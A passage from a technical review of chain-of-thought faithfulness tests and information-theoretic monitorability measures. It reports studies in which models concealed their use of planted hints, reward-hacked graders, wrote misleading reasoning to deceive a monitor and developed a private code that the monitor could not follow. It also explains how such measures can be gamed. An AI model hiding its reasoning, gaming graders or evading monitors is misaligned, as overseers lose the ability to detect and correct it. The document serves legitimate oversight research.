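| Task | Decision matched the model's own result | Decision matched the edited result | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% | 46% |
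| Checking facts | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking claims about tables | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting program output | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the first and last columns, which they report as about 18 to 23 points on three of the tasks. They conclude that models treat intermediate results as influential context but do not reliably base decisions on them.

But a gap of this size can arise without any bypass. If a model applied the rule correctly 70% of the time, and its errors before and after the edit were independent, it would be right both times in only 49% of cases. Comparing the first two columns is more informative. After the edit, consistency fell by 5 to 16 points on three tasks and rose on the fourth. The clearest sign of a bypass is on program output, where the consistency of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 74% to 17%. That model could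 probably work out the output from the code and ignore the edited trace.

Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This matters for oversight, because a doctor or teacher who edits a model's checklist is usually trying to correct it. Part of the difference may be due to difficulty, since corrections could only be tested on cases the model had got wrong. Stronger instructions helped little, but training models to follow edited results helped considerably. Having the model pass the intermediate result to a program that applied the rule removed most of the problem, as one would expect, because the program computes the answer from that result.

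### Planted hints

Unlike the tests described so far, which alter the reasoning, a hint test alters the prompt. It measures completeness. If a hint changes the answer, a complete chain of thought should mention the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports such a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The hints included an answer attributed to a Stanford professor, an answer hidden in fake metadata, and a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer.

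When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the more worrying kinds of hint, including unauthorized access, the rates were 41% and 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The summary *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that, relative to the rates on the easier MMLU questions, the rates on GPQA were 44% lower for Claude and 32% lower for R1. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for following wrong hints. The models followed the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they admitted it less than 2% of the time.

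Using a hint takes almost no reasoning. A comment on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* objects that a model can use one in a single pass through its layers without writing anything down, while monitoring is hoped to catch plans so complicated that the model has to write them out. Anthropic concedes that its tasks did not require written reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argues that consistent faithfulness is a higher standard than most safety analyses need. It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for difficult work rather than an account of every influence on the answer. A failed hint test shows that a model can leave out a simple influence, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could hide a long plan.

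The test also needs models that follow hints. Anthropic reported that some later Claude models did this too rarely for the test to remain informative. A 2026 replication on thirty models, ten of them Claude models, disputes this. Every model still followed some hints, although newer Claude models did so less often than earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, followed a wrong hint on 24% of eligible questions when a black square marked the suggested option.

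The replication defends hint tests as useful, but it also shows that their scores are sensitive to the choice of hints and judge. Models acknowledged relying on wrong hints more often than on correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points, so the mix of hints can change the result considerably. Two versions of Claude judging the same transcripts produced different estimates of how often R1 was faithful, and the replication could not reproduce the published figures for R1. Comparing hint scores from studies that used different judges or hints therefore makes little sense.

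### How much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning

Mediation analysis measures how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning mentions the hint. Let x be the original prompt and x_h the same prompt with a hint, and let z and z_h be the reasoning that the model writes for each. Suppose that the model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time for x with z, and 70% of the time for x_h with z_h. When an experimenter keeps the hint in the prompt but pastes in the original reasoning z, the rate is 35%. Then:

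total effect = 70 − 20 = 50 percentage points

direct effect = 35 − 20 = 15 percentage points

remainder = 50 − 15 = 35 percentage points

It is tempting to call the remainder the indirect effect, but the indirect effect depends on a combination that the experimenter has not yet tried, the original prompt with the hinted reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, define the effects on the probability p of the hinted answer as follows:

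direct effect = p(x_h, z) − p(x, z)

indirect effect = p(x, z_h) − p(x, z)

The remainder is p(x_h, z_h) − p(x_h, z), the effect of swapping the reasoning while the hint is in the prompt. The indirect effect is the effect of the same swap while the hint is absent. They are equal only if the reasoning has the same influence with and without the hint, which statisticians describe as having no interaction. Three possible results for the missing combination show the difference, with effects in percentage points:

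| Hinted answer for x with z_h | Indirect effect | Remainder | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 30% | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| 65% | 45 | 35 | −10 |

In the second row, the hinted reasoning affects the answer mainly when the hint is also in the prompt. It might include the claim that option C "fits the pattern above", which means little if the prompt contains no pattern. In the third row, the hint and the reasoning partly duplicate each other, so the direct and indirect effects add up to 60 points, more than the total effect of 50. An experimenter who skips the last combination would report 35 points in every row.

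The direct effect measures influence on the answer that bypasses the stated reasoning, so it shows how incomplete that reasoning is. An indirect effect means that changing the reasoning changes the answer, so the reasoning is necessary in one sense.

Zaman and Srivastava used this method on three small open models and three sets of questions. Under the usual hint test, the reasoning would have counted as unfaithful in at least 80% of the cases in which a hint changed the answer. But when the hint was a professor's suggestion, reasoning that never mentioned the hint still had a clear indirect effect in every combination of model and task. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata gave away the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked it.

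A model's failure to mention a hint does not prove that its reasoning was post-hoc. If a professor recommends option C and the model argues for C on scientific grounds, the argument may raise the probability of C even for a reader who never sees the recommendation. But an overseer would not learn why the model argued for C instead of B. Zaman and Srivastava call this incompleteness and distinguish it from unfaithfulness. Incompleteness is the failure that matters for a monitor looking for the use of leaked answers.

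They also let each model try repeatedly and measured how often at least one of k attempts mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, the rate reached almost 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the models often omit the hint only to keep their reasoning short. But the rate can only rise with k. A model that mentioned the hint in 14% of attempts would reach 91% after 16, and a monitor usually has only one attempt to check.

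The language model used to detect whether reasoning mentioned a hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on reasoning chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Tracing the reasoning inside the network

Mediation tests can also change activations instead of text. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, took the activations at the positions of the reasoning tokens and replaced them, one layer at a time, with activations from a run without reasoning. They recorded the drop d in the log-probability of a reference answer. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. Apart from adjustments for very small values, their mediation index is:

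index = max(0, d_reasoning − d_control) / (d_reasoning + d_control)

If the drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Averaged over all layers, the results for some of the 11 models were:

| Model | Average index | Share of layers with a positive index |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.014 | 1.9% |
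| Phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0% |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning matters more than size, since Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored far above the much larger Phi-4. They interpret values near zero as a possible sign that the model bypassed its stated reasoning, but warn that an early layer may instead have copied information from the reasoning to other positions. Replacing the activations at the reasoning tokens in later layers would then change nothing, even though the reasoning influenced the answer.

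The control can also push the index to zero, however much the model depends on its reasoning. This happens if the random positions include important parts of the question and both drops are equally large. The ranking is also a reason for caution, because DialoGPT-large, a 2019 chatbot that was not built to reason, scores twice as high as Phi-4.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. The researchers measured the causal effect of the shared features by removing them from the direct run and recording the drop in the answer's probability. They interpret a large drop as evidence of faithful reasoning. The two sets of features overlapped considerably in five open models, but cases with above-median overlap had an above-median causal effect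 only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

However, a model that ignored its reasoning would also do well on this test. It would work out the answer from the question both times, so the two runs would share the features that produce the answer, and removing those features would lower the answer's probability. The test shows which features support the direct answer, but not whether the written reasoning has any influence.

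### Choosing a test

When faithfulness tests disagree, it is hard to tell which is right without independent knowledge of how the model reached its answer. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to provide a standard by having two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. The experts judged 23% of the chains with correct answers unfaithful, and 52% of those with wrong answers. They agreed closely after discussion, but they saw only the text and looked for signs such as skipped steps. They could therefore have mistaken a smooth rationalization for faithful reasoning, or careless but genuine reasoning for unfaithful. The labels are useful for checking text-based tests, but they cannot show whether the reasoning influenced the answer.

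The choice of test therefore depends on which property matters and what access the tester has. The table matches each test with the closest information measure. Testers who have a model's weights can approximate some of the same quantities with the masking and gradient metrics described earlier.

| Test | Closest information measure | What it detects | What it misses | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
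| Truncating the reasoning | KL divergence between answers with full and with partial reasoning | Necessity of the missing text | Influences that the reasoning leaves out | Ability to supply partial reasoning |
| Adding mistakes | Information flow from Z to O with the prompt held fixed | Necessity of what the text claims | Whether the model follows the reasons or only a stated answer | Ability to supply edited reasoning |
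| Rewording | I(O;Z∣X,M) | Dependence on wording, such as a private code | Whether the model uses the meaning; codes that survive rewording | Ability to supply edited reasoning |
| Deleting one step | I(sᵢ;O∣X, other steps) | Steps that the model cannot do without | Steps that other steps duplicate | Ability to supply edited reasoning |
| Splitting dependence by logical support | I(O;σ∣X) and I(O; other steps∣X,σ) | Dependence on steps that do not support the answer | A bypass from prompt to answer | Token probabilities and a map of which steps support which |
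| Editing a structured result | Information flow from the structure to O | Whether the decision follows the edit | Whether a failure comes from a bypass or from misapplying the rule | Ability to edit the structure, and a task with a fixed rule |
| Planting a hint | I(X;O∣Z) | Completeness for that hint | Influence of reasoning that never mentions the hint; influences nobody planted | Control of the prompt, readable reasoning and a reliable judge |
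| Mediation with text | Natural direct and indirect effects | How much of a known influence takes each route | Whether the reasoning discloses the influence | Ability to combine any prompt with any reasoning, and answer probabilities or many samples |
| Probing for an early answer | Usable information about O in the activations | When the answer becomes readable | Whether the model uses the signal, or could still change its answer | Activations |
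| Replacing activations at reasoning tokens | Causal strength of the connections from those positions | Layers at which the answer still depends on those positions | Information already copied elsewhere | Ability to read and change activations |

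## Errors in estimating information from samples

The small systems in earlier sections had known probabilities, so their information values were exact. In a real test, an analyst has only samples. Estimates from samples tend to be too high when the true information is small, which can make an idle component look active. They tend to be too low when the true information is large, so a strong influence can look weak.

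### False information in small samples

Suppose an analyst collects 500 pairs of component readings and model outputs, and sorts the readings and outputs into ten categories each. The simplest estimate, called the plug-in estimate, puts the observed frequency of each combination into the formula for mutual information. If the component and the output are independent, the true value is 0, but the plug-in estimate averages about 0.12 bits. This error from chance alone is larger than the 0.08 bits carried by the decisive alarm described earlier, which fires on 1% of inputs.

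Chance makes some categories more common in a sample than they are in its source, and others rarer. The sample therefore looks more predictable than the source, and the entropy estimated from it is too low. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the size of this error. With n samples, a category of probability p lowers the estimate by about (1 − p)/(2n) nats, which adds up to (K − 1)/(2n) nats for K categories.

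Mutual information is H(S) + H(O) − H(S,O), and the last term has the largest error because the joint table has the most cells. For r categories of S and c categories of O, *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) combines the three errors:

bias = −(r − 1)/2n − (c − 1)/2n + (rc − 1)/2n = (r − 1)(c − 1)/2n

In the example, this is 9 × 9/1000 = 0.081 nats, or 0.117 bits. The usual correction, Miller–Madow, subtracts this amount from the estimate. It removes the average error but not the scatter. When S and O are independent, about one plug-in estimate in 20 exceeds 0.149 bits, so about one corrected estimate in 20 still exceeds 0.03 bits.

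The correction also assumes that the samples fill the table reasonably well. If some combinations never occur, *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) replaces (r − 1)(c − 1) with a smaller effective number. When the data are very sparse, no correction is reliable. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares four corrections on the internal states of neural networks. When many samples shared the same state, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between training runs. When few samples shared a state, it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.2 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. The other three corrections also failed, but they produced no impossible values that would have alerted the analyst.

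A shuffled baseline is more reliable because it does not depend on a formula. The analyst randomly reassigns the outputs among the component's readings, which destroys any real dependence, and recalculates the estimate. After a thousand shuffles, the average estimate shows how much information chance alone produces, and the share of shuffles with an estimate at least as high as that of the real data is a p-value.

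For I(S;O|X), the analyst needs several samples per prompt and must shuffle only among samples with the same prompt, because shuffling across prompts would also destroy the dependence that the prompt creates. The bias is also larger, because the samples are split into one table per prompt. With a two-valued component, a two-valued output and 50 prompts sampled 10 times each, the formula gives a bias of 0.07 bits, compared with 0.0014 bits for the same 500 samples in a single table. It is therefore better to sample a few prompts many times each and to keep only the categories that the safety claim is about.

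### Why no method can guarantee a large value

More careful statistics cannot remove the error when mutual information is high. McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved this limit for lower bounds, which are estimates that should not exceed the true value, in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. A lower bound that must hold with high confidence for every distribution cannot be much larger than the logarithm of the sample size.

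The argument starts with KL divergence, of which mutual information is a special case. Suppose an analyst knows a distribution P exactly, has N samples from another distribution Q, and wants a lower bound on D(P‖Q). A third distribution, Q′, draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P with probability 1/N. Every outcome is at least 1/N times as likely under Q′ as under P, so D(P‖Q′) is at most ln N. But N samples from Q′ have at least a one-in-four chance of containing no draw from P, in which case they look exactly like samples from Q. A method that is valid for Q′ can therefore rarely give a bound above ln N on samples from Q, even if D(P‖Q) is enormous.

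Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a limit on how much entropy samples can establish also applies to mutual information estimated from ordinary sampled pairs. If 1,000 sampled outputs are all different, the model might have fifty million equally likely outputs or a trillion, because a sample that size would usually contain no repeats in either case. A safe lower bound has to allow for the smaller number. The resulting theorem is that a 99% confidence lower bound computed from N samples will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time.

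With 10,000 samples, ln N is 9.2 nats (13 bits) and 2 ln N + 5 is 23.4 nats (34 bits). An analyst would need more than 90 trillion samples to guarantee 100 bits, even under the more generous formula. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) describes the necessary sample size as exponential in the mutual information.

The theorem still allows good estimates that lack such a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict the output without seeing the component and another to predict it from the component, then subtracting the second model's loss from the first's. This is essentially how researchers estimate usable information. The result can be large, but it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information, because either model may predict badly.

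The limit matters more when the output can carry more information. A long program, or the reasoning behind it, can carry hundreds of bits. A decision to refuse or comply carries at most 1 bit, so small-sample bias is a greater danger there than the limit.

### The 16-trace ceiling

Anwar and colleagues estimate I(O;Z|X) by having a model answer each prompt 16 times. For each output o, they compare its likelihood under the reasoning z that came before it with its average likelihood under all 16 reasoning traces:

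Î = ln P(o|x,z) − ln( (1/16) Σ P(o|x,zₖ) )

The average includes the output's own trace, so it is at least one sixteenth of P(o|x,z), even if the output has zero probability under the other 15 traces. The ratio of P(o|x,z) to the average therefore cannot exceed 16, which limits Î to ln 16 = 2.77 nats, or 4 bits.

Suppose a model picks one of M equally likely plans, writes it down and produces an output that only this plan leads to. The true information is ln M, but the estimate levels off:

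| Number of plans | True information (nats) | Average 16-trace estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 2.22 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 2.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 2.77 |

When the true information exceeds the ceiling, the estimate may barely change even if the reasoning loses the information a monitor needs. Suppose a program has one of 1,000 equally likely designs and, independently, is equally likely to cheat or not. If the reasoning reveals both the design and whether the program cheats, the true information is 7.60 nats and the estimate is 2.77 nats. If the reasoning reveals only the design, the true information falls by one bit (0.69 nats), to 6.91 nats, but the estimate falls by less than 0.01 nats.

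Anwar and colleagues also divide each estimate by the length of the output, so that a model can't raise its score just by writing more. This lowers the maximum to 0.28 nats per token for a 10-token answer and 0.028 for a 100-token program. A score of 0.025 would be close to the maximum for the program but low for the answer, so scores are hard to compare between tasks.

Doubling the number of traces raises the ceiling by only 1 bit but quadruples the number of scores, because the model has to score every output under every trace. Sixteen traces require 256 scores per prompt, and a thousand require a million.

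A cheaper remedy is to calculate an upper bound from the same scores. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, proved that the formula above gives a lower bound on average, and that leaving the output's own trace out of the sum gives an upper bound:

Û = ln P(o|x,z) − ln( (1/15) Σ P(o|x,zₖ), without the output's own trace )

Suppose that a typical output has a likelihood of 0.5 under its own trace and an average likelihood of 0.1 under the other traces. The lower bound is 1.39 nats and the upper bound is 1.61, so the estimate is fairly precise. If the average under the other traces is 0.001, the bounds are 2.74 and 6.21 nats, and the wide gap is a sign that the lower bound is near its maximum. If the average is 0.49, the upper bound is only 0.02 nats, which is evidence that the choice among these traces hardly matters.

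Both bounds hold only on average, so the analyst needs many prompts and a margin of error. They also require true likelihoods. *CLUB* (2020) describes another upper bound that has the same requirement. It averages the logarithms of the likelihoods instead of taking the logarithm of their average. If a learned model supplies approximate likelihoods, neither upper bound is guaranteed. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives tighter upper and lower bounds when the analyst also knows the probability of each value of the conditioning variable, but requires many intermediate sampling steps.

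### Neural estimators

Likelihoods are often unavailable, for example when the component is a list of thousands of activations and the analyst has only recorded pairs of activations and outputs. The analyst can instead train a neural network, called a critic, to distinguish real pairs from mismatched ones. The better it can do this, the more information the activations and outputs share.

InfoNCE, a common estimator of this kind, compares each real pair with the mismatched pairs in the same batch. The 16-trace estimator is a version of InfoNCE that uses known likelihoods instead of a critic, so both have the same kind of ceiling. For InfoNCE, the ceiling is the logarithm of the batch size, or 7 bits for a batch of 128. The MINE estimator avoids this ceiling, but its estimates vary a lot and, as Poole and colleagues point out, are neither upper nor lower bounds.

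Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared critics with two other families of estimators on artificial data and images whose true information they knew. They found no universal winner:

| Family | Method | Where it did well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor | Measures distances between samples | Data with few dimensions | Impractical on raw images |
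| Critic-based | Distinguishes real pairs from mismatched ones | Low information, even with 500 samples | Cannot reach high values |
| Generative | Learns the distributions themselves | High information and many dimensions | Needs many samples and tends to overestimate with few |

Compressing the data first made the estimates much more accurate. Critic-based estimators failed on raw photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. After another network had reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, MINE and InfoNCE were off by at most 0.03 nats, for true values of up to 2.3 nats.

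Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, explain that whether such estimates can succeed depends on how many underlying dimensions the two variables share, not on how many numbers describe them. When 10 shared dimensions carried 4 bits between two sets of 500 variables, 256 samples were enough for an accurate estimate. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 shared dimensions, about 100,000 samples recovered only part of the information.

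Abdelaleem and colleagues also propose a way to detect unreliable estimates. As a critic trains, its estimate on the training data keeps rising, even past the true value, because the critic memorizes individual pairs. Its estimate on separate test data rises and then collapses. They stop where the test estimate peaks and report the training estimate from that point. They then divide the data into two, three, and so on up to ten equal parts, repeat the estimate on each part, and plot the results against the number of parts. They extend a straight line through the points to estimate the value for unlimited data, with an error range, but report that the estimate failed if the points curve.

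This gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits on pairs of distorted images of handwritten digits that shared only the digit, compared with a true value of 3.32 bits. However, they acknowledge that a straight line can also appear when the critic is too simple to find the dependence, so it does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

Some distributions are difficult for every estimator. Mutual information is an average over individual pairs, and Foresti and colleagues show that a few rare pairs can dominate it. The alarm that fires on 1% of inputs is an example. With 100 samples, there is a 37% chance that it never fires, which makes the estimate zero. With 500 samples, the average still has a standard error of 0.03 bits around the true value of 0.08, even if the analyst knows exactly what each pair contributes. Deliberately triggering the alarm in half of the trials avoids this problem.

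### A low estimate does not show idleness

A lower bound on mutual information that exceeds zero by more than its margin of error is evidence that two variables depend on each other. A lower bound of zero is compatible with any amount of dependence, because the critic may be too weak, the sample may be too small, or the component may never have varied.

On the compressed photographs in the benchmarks, the nearest-neighbor method WKL had errors exactly as large as the true values, as it would if it always returned zero. Another nearest-neighbor method, KSG, was accurate to within 0.01 nats on the same data. An auditor who used only WKL could have concluded that variables sharing 2.3 nats were independent. Abdelaleem and colleagues also found that estimates stay near zero until the sample reaches a certain size, however flexible the critic is.

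Estimator designers usually worry more about overestimating information than underestimating it. Abdelaleem and colleagues stress that their procedure never significantly overestimated the true value, and they regard modest underestimates as a minor concern because these disappear with more data. This is sensible for a scientist who wants to avoid reporting a connection that does not exist, but underestimates are the more serious error for an auditor who wants to declare a component idle. Compressing the data is also risky for the auditor because it can discard the part of the signal that the model uses.

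To claim that a component is idle, the tester therefore needs an upper limit on its effect. For written reasoning, Û can provide this limit, but only for the kinds of reasoning the model normally writes. For a monitor or an internal state, the tester can set the component at random and use an equivalence test. The tester decides in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter, and claims idleness only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin.

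Suppose that a system stops 52% of dangerous actions with the alarm on and 50% with it off, and that the tester chose a margin of 5 percentage points:

| Trials in each condition | 90% interval for the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 to 14 points | Undetermined |
| 500 | −3 to 7 points | Undetermined |
| 5,000 | 0.4 to 3.6 points | Smaller than the margin, but probably not zero |

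With 100 trials, the alarm could still be preventing one dangerous action in eight. An ordinary significance test would find no effect with either 100 or 500 trials, but that wouldn't prove that the alarm did nothing. Similarly, if changing a component alters none of 300 outputs, the true rate of altered outputs could still be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence.

The margin is better set in terms of behavior than in bits. An alarm that stops five more dangerous actions in every hundred has a channel capacity of 0.002 bits if it raises the stop rate from 47.5% to 52.5%, but 0.027 bits if it raises the rate from 0% to 5%.

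As when measuring channel capacity, the tester has to use inputs on which the component should act and repeat the test with any backup switched off. Even then, the conclusion covers only the inputs and changes the tester tried.

### A test protocol

1. Write down the claim before collecting data, including the behavior it concerns and the smallest effect that would matter. Choose the number of trials so that the confidence interval will be narrower than this margin.
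2. Select inputs on which the component should act. Add harmless inputs as a separate group, and do not average the two groups together.
3. Set the component's state at random, or paste in alternative reasoning, and run each prompt several times in each condition. Repeat with any backup disabled.
4. Run the same analysis on two artificial components, one that determines the output and one that the system ignores. If the analysis cannot tell them apart at the planned sample size, it cannot be trusted on the real component.
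5. To claim influence, show that the effect exceeds a baseline shuffled within each prompt.
6. To claim idleness, show that the whole confidence interval lies within the margin, both with and without the backup. For reasoning text, report the upper bound as well as the lower one.
7. Report the behavior rates in each condition, the sample size, the units and any ceiling on the estimator. If the data support neither claim, report the result as undetermined.

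## Training on the measure and attempts to defeat it

The tests described so far suit a model that nobody has trained to score well and that is not trying to mislead the tester. Once developers reward a model for a high score, training favors any change that raises the score, including changes that don't improve oversight. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. A model could also defeat a test without being rewarded for its score if it can plan without writing the plan down or can choose what its written reasoning reveals.

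### How mutual information can rise without better oversight

Researchers have trained models to increase I(O;Z|X), the information that the reasoning Z provides about the output O once the prompt X is known. A model can increase this quantity in at least three ways that give a monitor little or no help.

A model can copy its answer into its reasoning. The reasoning then contains all the information in the output, so I(O;Z|X) reaches its maximum, H(O|X). This closes the information gap in the accuracy bound for real monitors, because the monitor can see what the output will be, but the elicitation error remains. A monitor that cannot tell whether a hundred lines of code are malicious does no better when the same lines also appear in the reasoning.

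A model trained on the measure can develop a private code. This raises I(O;Z|X,M), the information in the wording beyond its meaning M, and widens the information gap for any outside reader. The usual estimate does not penalize this because it uses the model's own likelihoods, and the model can decode its own wording.

The model can also write informatively about everything except the property of concern, Y. That raises I(O;Z|Y,X), the part of the total unrelated to Y. Suppose a program has one of eight equally likely designs and, independently, cheats half the time. Reasoning that reveals only whether the program cheats provides 1 bit, while reasoning that reveals only its design provides 3 bits. Training that replaced reasoning about cheating with reasoning about design would triple the measure but give the monitor no information about whether the program cheats.

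Anwar and colleagues prove that if training only adds content to the reasoning, no property of the output becomes harder for an ideal monitor to predict, and at least one becomes easier. But that property may not be the one that matters for safety, and training may also remove existing content. They warn that their measure is open to Goodhart's law for this reason among others.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

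Anwar and colleagues tested the idea on tasks that also rewarded cheating solutions, which they call hacks. In a Python task, programs had to pass two visible tests, so a model could write code that worked only for those two cases. In a mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In another task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The grader checked only whether the result compiled, so an empty statement would pass.

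In some runs, the model also earned a reward whenever a monitor reading its reasoning judged the work honest, which gave it a reason to deceive the monitor. The last row of the table shows runs with an added reward for reasoning that leads the monitor to the correct verdict. Unlike the information reward, this reward requires knowing which solutions are hacks.

| Rewards | Python: hacks | Python: monitor accuracy | Math: hacks | Math: monitor accuracy | Lean: hacks | Lean: monitor accuracy |
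|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 95.7% | 92.5% | 99.1% | 31.9% | 85.1% | 16.0% |
| Task and approval by the monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 96.9% | 6.4% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| The same plus information | 11.9% | 88.9% | 1.3% | 94.3% | 25.8% | 51.2% |
| The same plus correct verdicts | 5.5% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 6.3% | 80.8% |

In the mathematics and Lean tasks, the models' reasoning became misleading even when no reward depended on the monitor. They wrote what looked like real work and then submitted a hack.

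Adding the information reward sharply reduced hacking on all three tasks. The monitor's accuracy figures do not show that it became good at catching the remaining hacks, because accuracy depends on how common hacks are. With hacks in 11.9% of Python programs, a monitor that always answered "honest" would be right 88.1% of the time, almost as often as the real one. It would be right 98.7% of the time in mathematics and 74.2% in Lean, both better than the real monitor.

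The measure also became less informative once it was part of the reward. When the model was rewarded for the task and the monitor's approval, the information estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell together during training, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in Python and 0.87 in mathematics. With the information reward, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.04. Anwar and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward protects the reasoning from the pressure to deceive. The correlations may have dropped partly because accuracy stayed high and hardly varied. But in Lean, the information reward raised the estimate to about three times that of a model trained with a reliable grader (0.059 against 0.019 nats per token), while the monitor was right much less often (51% against 79%). Comparing these two models by mutual information would therefore favor the one on which the monitor was less accurate.

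### Checks for gaming

Copying increased substantially only in Lean, where 53% of chains of thought contained the complete output, compared with none for the model trained with a reliable grader. Many of the copies seem to have been drafts, since they usually appeared well before the end and the model sometimes revised them. Removing copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on every task.

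Anwar and colleagues then told a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, how the grading worked while they trained it on science questions. When the prompt explained that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of reasoning chains containing at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A prompt that described the estimator and how to exploit it raised the share to 26.0%. A judge model found deliberate gaming in about 1% of chains, and the researchers conclude that current models do not seem to game the reward.

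Under the prompt that led to the most copying, the information estimate was 26% higher than under the ordinary prompt. Accuracy also rose, from 81.6% to 91.3%, so copying may not explain the whole increase. Still, copying the answer is the easiest way to raise the estimate, and the model did so in more than half of its chains.

The estimator limits the gain from copying because it scores each chain against others for the same prompt. Copying an answer that every chain leads to therefore adds nothing to the score. This scoring also creates an incentive to vary outputs needlessly, but they became only slightly more varied when the model had information about how the grading worked.

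A private code is the more serious danger. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a small model for both solving equations and making a monitor expect it to fail. After they added the information reward, one of five runs stopped deceiving the monitor, three still partly deceived it, and one developed the near-code mentioned earlier, which the monitor could not follow. That last run had the least readable reasoning but by far the highest information estimate. It also lost accuracy, which suggests that small models found such codes difficult to use. Anwar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, calculating the estimate with the monitor's likelihoods instead of the model's own, which would reward only information that the monitor can use.

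### A separate training stage

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, uses the information reward in a separate stage after ordinary training. This stage does not reward solving tasks or satisfying a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. It also changes the objective in two ways.

One change focuses training on the least informative reasoning, because average informativeness can rise when clear reasoning becomes clearer, even if the reasoning chains that hide something stay the same. The method compares chains written for the same prompt and caps their rewards so that the most informative quarter get no extra reward for becoming more informative.

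The other change limits how far the model may alter what it does after a given chain of thought. The limit uses the chi-squared divergence between the new and the original output probabilities:

χ² = Σ P_new(o|x,z)² / P_old(o|x,z) − 1

Suppose the original model cheats 10% of the time after reasoning that begins with a certain phrase. If training turned that phrase into a code for cheating, so that the model always cheated after it, the divergence would be 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. The training is meant to keep the average divergence at or below a budget of between 0.4 and 1, which discourages new codes. A limit on the overall frequency of each output would not discourage them, because the model could cheat as often as before while changing which texts signal it. Neither limit would remove a code that the original model already had.

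According to the paper, a model can improve under these rules either by continuing to cheat but saying so, or by switching to reasoning that leads to honest work. The method does not favor either one.

The researchers first applied it to a Python model that had learned to hack and to hide its hacks:

| Training | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks caught by the monitor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
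| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for length only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Without the focus on the least informative chains | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| Without the chi-squared limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

With the full method, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%, mostly because there was less hacking. The monitor still missed more than three in five of the remaining hacks. The table also shows that a single summary score can mislead. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the share of bad behavior that a monitor catches by the share of good behavior that it correctly clears. By that score, the version without the chi-squared limit would beat the full method, 44% to 36%, although it wrote fewer than half as many correct programs.

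Almost all of the improvement came from the reasoning the retrained model wrote before the program, rather than from a change in how it turned reasoning into code. When the researchers pasted this reasoning into the original model, 47.6% of the original model's programs were correct, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning. The retrained model reached 48.2% with the same reasoning.

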